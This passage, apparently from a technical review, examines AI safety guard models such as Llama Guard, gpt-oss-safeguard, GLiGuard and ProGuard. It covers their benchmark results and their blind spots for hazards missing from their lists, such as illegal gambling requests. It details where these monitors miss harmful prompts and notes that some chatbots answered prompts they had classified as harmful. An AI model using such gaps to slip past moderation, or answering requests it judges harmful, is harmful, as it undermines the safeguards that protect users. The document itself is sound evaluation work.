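The results across languages don't settle the matter either. T3's AUROC on a collection of toxic prompts was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages, although Ganguly and colleagues say they trained it only on English. They conclude that harmful text has a similar geometric signature in every language. But the scores could also be this steady if T3 were detecting something else that the collection's prompts share in every language, and no test included harmless prompts from the same collection.

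T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with only 1,000 safe prompts, which is another clue that it mostly learns the form of its reference texts. A thousand prompts can't represent everything people might harmlessly ask a chatbot, but they are enough to show what a typical chatbot instruction looks like. Needing so little safe data also helps operators of narrow services, where the form and subject of legitimate messages vary little.

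The gambling request has the same form as T3's safe prompts, and business writing is a common subject in such collections. T3's result on BeaverTails is therefore a better guide than its result on OffensEval to how it would classify the request. At a 5% false-alarm rate, T3 missed seven of every eight harmful questions in BeaverTails.

### Where safe and harmful text overlap

Better encoders or better reference data could fix some of these failures, but any such detector has a limit. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot, in exactly the same words, how to get a website back online after a regulator has blocked it. Ninety-nine run lawful businesses that broke a paperwork rule, and one runs an illegal gambling site. A detector given only the message can either pass all 100 and miss the gambling operator, or flag all 100 and obstruct 99 legitimate customers. More data doesn't help, because the messages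 are identical.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They study methods that learn only from familiar data and are then used on data that includes unfamiliar inputs of any kind, in any proportion. They call the problem learnable if a method's error approaches the best achievable as it gets more familiar examples. The problem is not learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and the available detectors could avoid either type of error separately, for example by flagging everything or nothing. The best choice for the 100 identical messages depends on how many of the senders are harmful, and safe messages alone contain no information about that.

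Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition, in which the method knows in advance what share of inputs will be unfamiliar. Such a method can sometimes reach the best achievable result even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but that result still includes mistakes on the overlapping inputs.

Keeping the two groups apart isn't enough by itself. Fang and colleagues proved this for some families of detectors, and Garov and Chaudhuri extended it to all detectors. If all that is known is that no input belongs to both groups, a harmful input could be arbitrarily close to a safe one. However many safe examples a method has, infinitely many arrangements of safe and harmful regions would fit them equally well. Extra conditions change the answer:

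| What is true of safe and unfamiliar inputs | Can enough safe examples bring the error close to zero? |
|---|---|
| They overlap | No |
| They never overlap, but nothing else is known | Not in general |
| They are always separated by at least a fixed distance | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly | Yes |

In the two favourable cases, the number of safe examples needed depends on the situation and has no upper limit, so no one can calculate in advance how many will be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability. If the region of safe inputs also has a known maximum size, a single number of examples is enough for every situation, and the problem is uniformly learnable.

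For inputs separated by a fixed distance, their method accepts anything within that distance of a known safe example and rejects everything else. T3's precision measure applies a similar rule, but the distance varies between safe prompts. For messages, the distance is between embeddings, so the guarantee holds only if the encoder places every harmful request at least a fixed distance from every safe one. Tweets and chatbot instructions probably meet this condition fairly well, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. But a request for help with an illegal gambling site, phrased as a question about payments, is likely to be very close to a lawful business's question about payments.

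The theorems describe the worst case and don't rule out a useful filter. They also apply to whatever input the detector receives, so inputs that overlap as single messages may be separable with more context, such as an earlier mention of betting odds. *PROOD* (2025) adds context by using the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message. The reply can be clearly harmful even when the request is vague, as when a student's innocent-looking chemistry question produces a recipe for an explosive.

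Ganguly and colleagues also ran T3 on replies while a small language model was still writing them. Checking the text at short intervals slowed generation by 6% at most, so the method is fast enough for this use. Those tests measured only speed, not whether T3 recognised harmful replies. Checking replies also can't distinguish between the 100 people with blocked websites, because the chatbot would give all of them the same advice.

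## Language models that read the list of hazards at run time

A policy-reading guard is a guard model that receives the hazard definitions as text each time it runs, together with the message it has to judge. Its operator may not need examples of a new hazard if they can describe it. If gambling requests start getting past the five-label classifier, its operator has to collect examples and retrain it, whereas the operator of a policy-reading guard can add a paragraph about illegal gambling to the prompt the same day.

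Reading the list at run time only helps once somebody has noticed the hazard and defined it. ProGuard is a guard model meant for the harder case of naming hazards that are missing from its list and have no definition. Another method is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful, which requires no list.

### From a definition to a score

A policy-reading guard that writes out its verdict works like this:

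1. The operator's software builds a prompt from some instructions, the hazard categories with their definitions, and the message.
2. The language model processes the prompt and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
3. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", usually followed by the code of the violated category.
4. The software turns the probabilities of those two words into a score.

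For the last step, Ganguly and colleagues used this formula:

p(safe) = exp(ℓ_safe) / (exp(ℓ_safe) + exp(ℓ_unsafe))

Here ℓ is the log-probability of each word, and the harm score is 1 − p(safe). The table gives invented figures for the gambling request when it is checked against two different lists of hazards.

| Definitions in the prompt | Probability of "unsafe" | Probability of "safe" | Harm score |
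|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| The same four, plus illegal gambling | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The model and the message are the same in both rows. Only the definitions have changed.

Operators should not treat such a score as a true probability. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, found that they averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy.

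The guard estimates p(y | x, t), where t is the text of the definitions. Like other guard models that write out a verdict, it is a discriminative classifier, and its score does not indicate whether a message is unlike its training data.

Pretraining is the reason to expect good results on a new hazard. Meta fine-tunes each Llama Guard model from a pretrained language model (*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024), and the pretraining text probably covered illegal gambling. Even if the fine-tuning data did not, a definition in the prompt can connect the "unsafe" label to what the model learned in pretraining. The five-label classifier may have had the same pretraining, but it has no input where an operator could supply a definition.

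### Llama Guard and other people's lists

Meta introduced this design for chatbots in *Llama Guard* (2023). On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) of 0.945 on users' prompts and 0.953 on chatbot replies.

Meta then tested it on outside datasets without further training, putting each dataset's categories in the prompt. On a dataset published by OpenAI, it scored 0.847, close to the score of OpenAI's own moderation service. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots, it scored 0.626, which was low but better than the other methods tested.

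These results show that a guard can work with someone else's wording, but they provide little evidence about novel hazards, because OpenAI's collection covers sexual content, hate, violence and harassment, which are among the most common harms in safety datasets. A fairer test of how a guard would handle gambling would remove a hazard from the training data and then define it in the prompt.

The list of hazards can strongly affect how much a guard flags. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three moderation models on 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality therapy conversations. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of the annotated items as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialised advice, a category that the other two lists lack. Giving advice is part of a therapist's job, so most of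 these flags were probably useless. An operator could delete that category from Llama Guard's prompt, but the study did not test whether this would remove the flags.

A short list can cause a model to miss harms. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and *Safety-Flag* found that the model missed most of the harms in BeaverTails.

Some guard models, such as Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, write their verdict as text but do not take a new list of hazards. In a test on conversations with AI companions, *CompanionSafe* (2026) put its own 13 categories into the policy section of Llama Guard 3's prompt, but kept Qwen3Guard's standard template, which has a fixed policy. The CompanionSafe team later fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 examples of its categories, so it evidently did not think definitions alone were enough.

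Safety training may even make a model worse at applying a new policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which used the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, Llama Guard 4 did worse than the general model it was built on, even with the policy in its prompt. Two people labelling the same posts under that policy mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so the policy was clear enough to apply.

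### Models trained to reason from a policy

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fine-tuned from its general gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as trained to label content by reasoning from a provided policy. They write out their reasoning before the label, so a reviewer can check which part of the policy they applied.

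OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for subtle kinds of content, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where an explained label matters more than speed. Newly discovered hazards usually have too few examples. Speed and cost are drawbacks. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, which uses the same approach internally, has spent up to 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning in some recent launches.

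Reasoning also makes the score harder to calculate. After the model has written some reasoning, r, the probability of its label is p(y | x, t, r), which is usually close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already reached a conclusion. The probability an operator wants averages over everything the model might have written:

p(y | x, t) = Σᵣ p(r | x, t) · p(y | x, t, r)

An operator can estimate the guard's score by running it ten times, since adding up every possible piece of reasoning is infeasible. If seven runs end in "violates", the score is about 0.7. This takes ten times as much compute as a single run.

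OpenAI tested the models by putting several policies into one prompt. Its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* counts a text as right only if the model's labels are correct under every policy in the prompt. By this measure, the larger model got 46.3% of the texts right and GPT-5, a much bigger general model, got 43.2%. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore more informative than the scores themselves, though OpenAI wrote both the policies and the correct labels.

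OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. For a familiar hazard with plenty of training data, an ordinary classifier may be the better choice, and it will be much faster.

Independent results are less favorable. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guard models on 79,331 texts covering violence, hate, self-harm, health misinformation and other harms. Qwen Guard caught 84% of the harmful texts, while Llama Guard 12B and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B missed up to 75%. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on the policy it was given, because the model is meant to pass anything the policy allows. This partly excuses the result, but it is also a weakness, because detection depends on how well the operator writes the policy. OpenAI and ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open safety tools,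 have published a *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* on how to write policies and how long to make them.

In March 2026, OpenAI published teen safety policies written as prompts for these models (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Developers already running gpt-oss-safeguard could add the new rules without downloading a new model.

### Training on more than one list

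A guard that sees the same list of hazards in every training example can learn to ignore it, because an unchanging list gives no information about the correct label. The model can reduce its training loss just as well by memorising which texts are unsafe. Changing the list in the prompt might then have little effect on the verdict.

Training on several lists should help, because the correct answer then depends on the definitions. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, a model trained this way for Roblox, an online games platform with many young users. It is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on more than 384,000 examples. Some come from three public safety collections (Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails), each with its own categories. The Roblox team kept the original labels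 and treated each category as a separate task, where many developers would translate them into one shared taxonomy.

The rest of the training data is synthetic. One language model read Roblox's policy and wrote prompts designed to elicit content that violates it, three others wrote replies, and stronger models judged whether each reply broke the rules. The team also generated written reasons for some of the labels, and varied the order of the reason, label and category during training so that the model wouldn't depend on one output format.

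To test guard models on a longer list, the team released RobloxGuard-Eval, a set of 2,872 prompts and replies. At least two of three policy experts had to agree on each label. The set has 23 categories, including "None" for the 1,980 examples that violate nothing. The other 892 examples cover hazards found on most lists, such as terrorism and hate speech, and some that matter mainly to Roblox, such as directing users off the platform or soliciting donations. The gambling request would probably belong under "illegal and regulated goods and activities", which has 124 examples. Eight categories, including intellectual property with one example, have eight or fewer, which is too few to measure how well a guard handles them.

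RobloxGuard-Eval also doesn't show how Roblox Guard handles an unfamiliar list, because the model's synthetic training data came from the same policy as the benchmark. ToxicChat is a better test because it wasn't in the training data. Nandwana and colleagues report a record result on it, but toxicity is a familiar harm. They also report a record on BeaverTails, one of the collections they trained on.

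Their data preparation included a test that is arguably more relevant to novel hazards. They compared the labels of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with those of human experts on held-out data. GPT-4o caught 90.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the acceptable examples. That is good enough to label training data, but a filter that blocks messages automatically would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

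Guards can also perform poorly when the hazards stay the same and only the strictness changes. A children's service might prohibit a mild insult that an adult forum allows. *FlexGuard* (2026) found that moderation models that did well at one level of strictness could do much worse at another. The paper proposes a guard that outputs a continuous risk score, so that each operator can set its own threshold. This works for known hazards that vary in severity, but not for a hazard that the guard scores as harmless regardless of severity.

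### Reading labels without writing text

A classifier can take its labels as input without being a text generator. GLiGuard, which Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built at the company Fastino Labs, is an encoder with only 0.3 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. The software writes the tasks and their possible labels in front of the message, with a special marker before each label. One task might be "prompt safety classification", with the labels "safe" and "unsafe".
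2. The encoder processes everything together. Every position can draw on every other, so the internal representation of a label depends on the message, and the other way round.
3. The software takes the list of numbers at each label's marker, and a small network turns each list into a logit.
4. Where only one label can apply, a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Where several can apply, as with types of harm, each logit goes through its own sigmoid and the threshold is 0.5.

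The five-label classifier has one fixed output per label, whereas GLiGuard uses the same small network for every label and distinguishes the labels by their text. It calculates all the scores in a single pass. Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on WildGuard's data, with 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak that GPT-4.1 had labelled.

They compared it with larger guard models on five sets of prompts and four sets of replies. The table gives the average F1 for six of the seven models.

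| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6 | 66.5 |

GLiGuard is nearly as accurate as the best models and far faster. It took 26 milliseconds on a 64-token text, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

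GLiGuard also uses the category labels in its final verdict, marking a prompt unsafe if the safety task labels it unsafe or if any harm category applies. Adding the second condition raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful prompts, and lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation data, where it caused more false alarms. The average gain was 0.7 points. Zaratiana and colleagues chose this rule because it scored best on the same benchmarks they report, so the 87.7 is slightly inflated.

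GLiGuard may not detect illegal gambling if an operator simply adds that label to its list. The GLiGuard paper says that users can combine the supported tasks and labels as they like, but it leaves tests on other lists to future work. GLiGuard was trained on only one set of harm categories, so it may have more or less memorized its 14 labels. A small encoder like GLiGuard has also learned less from pretraining than a model with billions of parameters, and a two-word label gives it less information than a paragraph of policy.

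### Asking only whether a text is harmful

The simplest policy is to ask only whether a user's prompt is harmful or benign. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) gave this task to general language models without training them as guards. Their benchmark, BELLS, compared these models with specialised safety products on 11 categories of harm.

GPT-4 caught about 87% of direct harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught between 43% and 87%, depending on the category. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts caught in six categories.

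| Category | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 70.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and deception | 86.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Harassment and discrimination | 56.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Privacy | 43.3 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| Disinformation | 46.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Expert advice | 46.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

Each category appears to have about 30 prompts, based on the percentages, so a ten-point difference is only three prompts. Most of the gaps in the table are much bigger than that.

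Expert advice is the only category in which Llama Guard 4 beat both general models. A request for medical or legal advice doesn't look harmful and is a violation only if a policy forbids it. Llama Guard's list includes specialised advice, but the bare question doesn't mention it. A general model asked this question will therefore probably catch new hazards that most people would recognise as harmful, and miss those that are violations only under a particular policy. Illegal gambling is somewhere in between, because the model might recognise the crime or might treat the request as a business owner's ordinary website problem.

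Mariaccia and colleagues argue that misuse detection depends mainly on a model's general capabilities, because harmful content can be "of a completely new nature". Their results fit this but can't separate the effects of general pretraining from those of safety training. OpenAI and Anthropic train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and that training probably covered most of the 11 categories. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This suggests that the models use more than learned refusals to classify prompts.

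BELLS did not compare language models with the strongest possible specialised products. Several of the products did very badly on plain harmful questions, and LLM Guard caught almost none, but some, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, are meant to detect jailbreak attempts rather than harmful subjects. Mariaccia and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the systems they tested.

### Specialists catch up

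A successor benchmark, BELLS-O, gave a different result. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The general models all got the same prompt, and the specialised guards used their own formats. The test of users' prompts has 100 harmful samples in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. These three systems led it, with no statistically significant difference in detection between them:

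| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |

The results for chatbot replies were similar, with five systems, including both types, scoring between 94.3% and 96.1%. In an earlier version with 28 systems, Waibl and colleagues put the best specialists at about 95% and the best general models at 94%. The reversal since BELLS probably comes more from newer specialists than from a decline in general models, because Qwen3Guard wasn't in the earlier comparison.

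General models also had a higher median detection rate for jailbreaks on three of four datasets. Their advantage was clearest on harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. The median specialised system wrongly flagged 50.4% of these, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors react to the form of an attack rather than the harm behind it. A density model can similarly mistake the fire chief's speech for harmful because it is unusual.

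Newer and larger general models rarely caught more jailbreaks than older and smaller ones, which suggests that general capability is not the main factor. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and its predecessor GPT-5.2 caught 90.5%, though GPT-5.4 raised slightly fewer false alarms. Greater capability seems to help these models more in recognizing harmless messages than in detecting harmful ones.

In Waibl and colleagues' first run, Ministral 3B scored highest by a wide margin, at about 97%. They had used another Mistral model to write the synthetic harmful prompts, and they suspected that Ministral was picking up traces of that model's style, which would have inflated its score. After a different model paraphrased the prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

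BELLS and BELLS-O both test systems on listed harms, in categories drawn from existing policies and taxonomies. BELLS-O also keeps only samples that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so it might have excluded the gambling request. A system that catches 95% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O will probably catch a smaller share of requests like that one.

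## Recognising and naming a hazard that is on no list

Suppose an operator gives a guard model a written policy that defines four hazards (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), and a user then sends a request about illegal gambling. To help with this unforeseen hazard, the model has to classify the request as harmful, detect that none of the four definitions covers it, and generate a name such as "illegal gambling". The operator could then search past messages for similar requests and write a definition.

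When a guard files a request about an unlisted hazard, such as gambling, under a listed one, such as violence, the system still blocks the request. But the operator sees only a few more "violent" requests than usual and doesn't learn that people are asking about gambling.

### Why models choose a listed category

Some prompts require a model to choose from the categories they list. The standard prompt in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on the guard model of that name, lists categories such as drug crimes and hacker attacks, plus "safe", and asks for the single most relevant one. The model would probably label the gambling request "economic crimes" or "safe". Operators can add their own categories.

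Models may also choose an option that they would not accept if asked about it separately. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, argue that language models may answer multiple-choice questions by elimination.

Current models can still be confident in an answer when no choice on the list is correct. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each choice on a list instead of writing text: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. On lists with no correct choice, their average confidence in the answer they gave ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and dataset. Adding "none of the above" to the list helped much more in some cases than in others.

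| Wrong choices on the list | How often the models chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|
| Random tools or passages | 93–100% |
| Passages supplied as distractors for the same question | 79–88% |
| Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights | 7–37% |

Harm categories are more like the legal articles than the random tools, because they overlap and a model can stretch most of them to cover a neighbouring case. But the legal result probably exaggerates the problem. None of the ten articles had been violated in those cases, so a correct answer required a legal judgement as well as noticing that none of the articles fitted.

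GPT-6 Luna Decisions also refused to answer 46% of the lists of random choices. An operator might treat a refusal as a sign that no category fits, but the model gives no reason for refusing.

### How ProGuard learns to propose a category

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to train a guard for this task. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that processes text and images, and trained it on about 87,000 examples, split almost evenly between text, images, and text with images. Their taxonomy has 11 categories and 28 subcategories. Three other models each assigned a category to every harmful example, and the researchers kept the examples on which at least two agreed.

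Every training example comes with its own version of the taxonomy in the prompt. The software sometimes shows only the 11 main categories, shuffles the codes so that the model can't memorise them, and removes some categories at random. The model has to give the code of the right category if it is still there, and otherwise propose a name of about four words.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores. For each example it writes 16, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An answer in the wrong format gets nothing. Otherwise, for a harmful example, the points are:

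- 1 for correctly labelling the user's request safe or unsafe, and another 1 for the chatbot's reply if there is one;
- 0.5 for correctly judging whether the category is on the list;
- up to 0.5 more for the right code or, if the category is missing, for a good name.

To score a name, the software compares it with a "synonym bank", five alternative names that the researchers wrote for the missing category. An embedding model gives each comparison a similarity, where 1 means identical. The software then makes two calculations and awards the larger result, or zero if both are negative:

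- (highest similarity − 0.7) / 0.6
- (average similarity − 0.6) / 0.8

The printed formula uses the highest similarity in both, but the accompanying text describes the second as an average. The lower threshold for the average lets a vague guess in the right area earn some credit early in training.

Suppose the gambling request arrives when "financial crime" is missing from the list. The synonym bank for that category includes "illicit financial activity" and "illegal money-related operations". Two possible answers would score as follows, using invented similarities.

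| Proposed name | Highest similarity | Average similarity | Points for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal money schemes | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Illegal gambling site | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Both answers also earn 1 point for "unsafe" and 0.5 for recognising that the category is missing, for totals of 1.80 and 1.56. An answer that filed the request under a listed hazard would get 1. The reward therefore discourages forcing a request into a listed category, but it can favour the vaguer name because it is meant to reward matching the designers' category. An operator would probably find "illegal gambling site" more useful.

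### Testing with half the list removed

Yu and colleagues tested the model on seven collections of harmful examples. They removed half of each collection's categories at random, then measured how well models recognised that an example's category was missing and how good their proposed names were. The naming score is the average reward for names, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

| Collection | ProGuard-7B, F1 | GPT-4o-mini, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 | ProGuard-7B, naming | Gemini 2.5 Flash, naming |
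|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (text) | 63.6 | 35.7 | 31.8 | 20.3 | 15.8 |
| OpenAI moderation (text) | 67.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 36.5 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 63.1 | 51.1 | 43.2 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 66.9 | 57.1 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| ProGuard's own text | 56.9 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 11.3 |
| ProGuard's own text with images | 60.3 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 26.9 | 4.4 |
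| ProGuard's own images | 57.6 | 48.4 | 15.0 | 18.8 | 4.6 |

ProGuard-7B has the highest F1 on every collection, but it exceeds 66.7 on only two, by 1.2 and 0.2 points. A program that always answers "unlisted" would score 66.7 if half the examples belonged to a category missing from the list, because it would find all of them and be right half the time.

Yu and colleagues don't report the share of test examples whose category was missing. Removing half the categories removes half the examples only on average, because some categories are much bigger than others. If the software drew a new list for every example, as it did in training, the share should be close to half. If it drew only one list for each collection, the share could be quite different. If the share were 40%, the program that always answers "unlisted" would score 57.

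They also don't define which answer counts as positive in the F1. "Unlisted" is the natural reading. If they instead averaged the F1 scores for "listed" and "unlisted", the always-"unlisted" program would score only 33, and ProGuard's results would be clearly better.

Even under the natural reading, an F1 close to the score for always answering "unlisted" doesn't prove that a model is guessing. Three imaginary detectors illustrate this, each given 1,000 harmful examples, 500 of them unlisted.

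| Detector | Unlisted examples found | Listed examples wrongly called unlisted | F1 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unlisted" | 500 | 500 | 66.7 | 50% |
| Answers "unlisted" at random, 83% of the time | 415 | 415 | 62.4 | 50% |
| Can often tell the difference | 265 | 85 | 62.4 | 68% |

ProGuard-7B's average F1 is 62.3, which fits either of the last two. Another test by Yu and colleagues helps to decide between them. It measured how often models gave harmful examples the right category, apparently from the complete list. ProGuard-7B was right 77% of the time on both the OpenAI collection and its own text. A model that answered "unlisted" regardless of the input could not do that. On LlavaGuard, however, it was right only 30% of the time, so its F1 of 66.9 there may come largely from answering "unlisted" too often.

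The general models have the opposite problem. If half the images in ProGuard's own collection showed unlisted hazards, Gemini's F1 of 15 means it recognised only about 8 or 9% of them, unless it did worse than random guessing. Yu and colleagues conclude that such models force harmful inputs into existing categories.

Some of that forcing is reasonable. OpenAI's taxonomy has separate categories for hate, violence and threatening hate. If only threatening hate is missing from the list, a sensible moderator would file a racist threat under hate, but this counts as a mistake in the test. Aegis 2.0 has a category for illegal activity that could cover fraud in the same way.

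GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with the general models of late 2026. Munot's decision models are current, and their results suggest that closely related categories remain hard to tell apart. However, those models chose among tools, passages and legal articles rather than hazards.

### Whose names the model learns

ProGuard-7B is much better than Gemini at naming only on the three collections that use ProGuard's own taxonomy, where its average naming score is 26.1 and Gemini's is 6.8. On the four outside collections, the averages are 17.8 and 17.6. Reinforcement learning rewarded ProGuard for names close to its designers' synonyms, so it should do best on its own taxonomy. GPT-4o-mini recognised some missing categories but scored below 1 for naming on six of the seven collections, perhaps because its names were too long or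 too general.

To check the reward against human judgement, Yu and colleagues showed experts pairs of names that the model had proposed during training and asked which was closer to the true category. With 30 pairs per category, the experts agreed with the reward more than 80% of the time in every category. This is good evidence that the reward measures closeness to the designers' concept. The comparison didn't test whether an operator would find the name useful, or whether the input was harmful.

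In one published example, a user shares a photo of dogs behind rusted wire and asks what unethical confinement practices it might imply. With no categories in its prompt, ProGuard-7B labels the request unsafe and proposes the name "Animal Cruelty". The name describes the subject well, but an animal welfare inspector might ask the same question. The unsafe label may come from the training data, since the researchers treated every request in the BeaverTails-V source collection as unsafe.

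### Following another developer's list

The test of listed categories also shows that Llama Guard models are poor at following a taxonomy that isn't their own. The table gives the percentage of harmful examples that each model put in the right category.

| List in the prompt | Categories | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 12B | ProGuard-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 8 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 76.6 | 88.4 |
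| Aegis 2.0 | 21 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 49.0 | 63.2 |
| ProGuard's own text | 11 main, 28 sub | 23.5 | 23.2 | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| BeaverTails-V | 20 | – | 10.1 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| LlavaGuard | 8 | – | 7.1 | 29.9 | 48.5 |

Llama Guard does best on OpenAI's short list of familiar harms. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 87 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a failure to recognise harm doesn't explain most of its errors on other lists. If an operator adds a gambling definition to its prompt, it may block more gambling requests but report them under the wrong code. ProGuard follows other lists better, but Gemini, which had no special training for the task, beats it on all four outside lists.

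### When "safe" is the right answer

ProGuard is trained on the assumption that a harmful input remains harmful when its category is removed from the list. Many operators instead write a policy to define what they prohibit and expect the guard to allow everything else. In the therapy case, deleting "specialised advice" from the policy should make the guard stop flagging advice.

*LPG* (2026) uses this second convention, deleting only the rule that each unsafe example broke so that the correct answer becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its answer in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply custom rules, did so in only 36%. Under ProGuard's convention, DynaGuard's unchanged answers could count as recognising an unlisted harm. With every rule deleted, all three defaulted to "safe", so these models offer little protection against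 hazards that nobody has described.

*SingGuard* (2026) also bases each verdict on the rules in force, and it trains its guard on altered policies with labels changed to match. An operator who wants both to enforce the current policy and to catch inputs that look harmful but that the policy doesn't cover needs a separate answer for each, but ProGuard outputs a single label.

### Removed categories and real gaps

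Removing categories from a prompt tests whether a model notices that a list is incomplete, but not whether it can recognise a harm that nobody has described. Yu and colleagues knew every category they removed, wrote synonyms for it, and had examples of it in the training data. Most of the outside lists have similar categories, including violence, sexual content and self-harm, all of which the base model had surely encountered in pretraining.

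Islam and Surdeanu's test is stricter in one respect, because they removed four topics from the training data. However, their model only had to label prompts unsafe. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) gave Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model, 64 labelled online posts and search results, some illicit and some harmless, with or without examples of the category under test. The table gives the percentage of illicit texts Mistral caught in four of the 12 categories.

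| Category | No examples at all | Examples of other categories only | Examples including this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 51.2 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| Gambling | 59.9 | 67.1 | 80.4 |
| Surrogacy | 75.0 | 76.4 | 98.8 |
| Illicit advertising services | 72.6 | 62.7 | 91.8 |

Leaving out the relevant examples lowered the score by less than 6 points for seven of the 12 categories, but by 13 points for gambling. The model was worse at catching illicit advertising services when given examples of other crimes than when given none. The gambling texts are advertisements, which should be easier to recognise than a polite request about payments. With the full set of examples, the model also wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless texts.

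The gaps that Ming and colleagues found in live traffic are a better guide to what happens when developers actually overlook something. Before retraining, the security company Sangfor's own guard caught 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. The table compares it with other guards by F1 (harmful versus harmless) on three kinds of harm it had not been trained to handle.

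| Guard | Gambling | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Misinformation that could cause physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 8.6 | 0.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 28.8 | 0.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.2 | 21.2 | 55.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.2 | 10.6 | 88.8 |
| Sangfor's guard before retraining | 52.4 | 21.6 | 61.0 |
| Sangfor's guard after retraining on that harm | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

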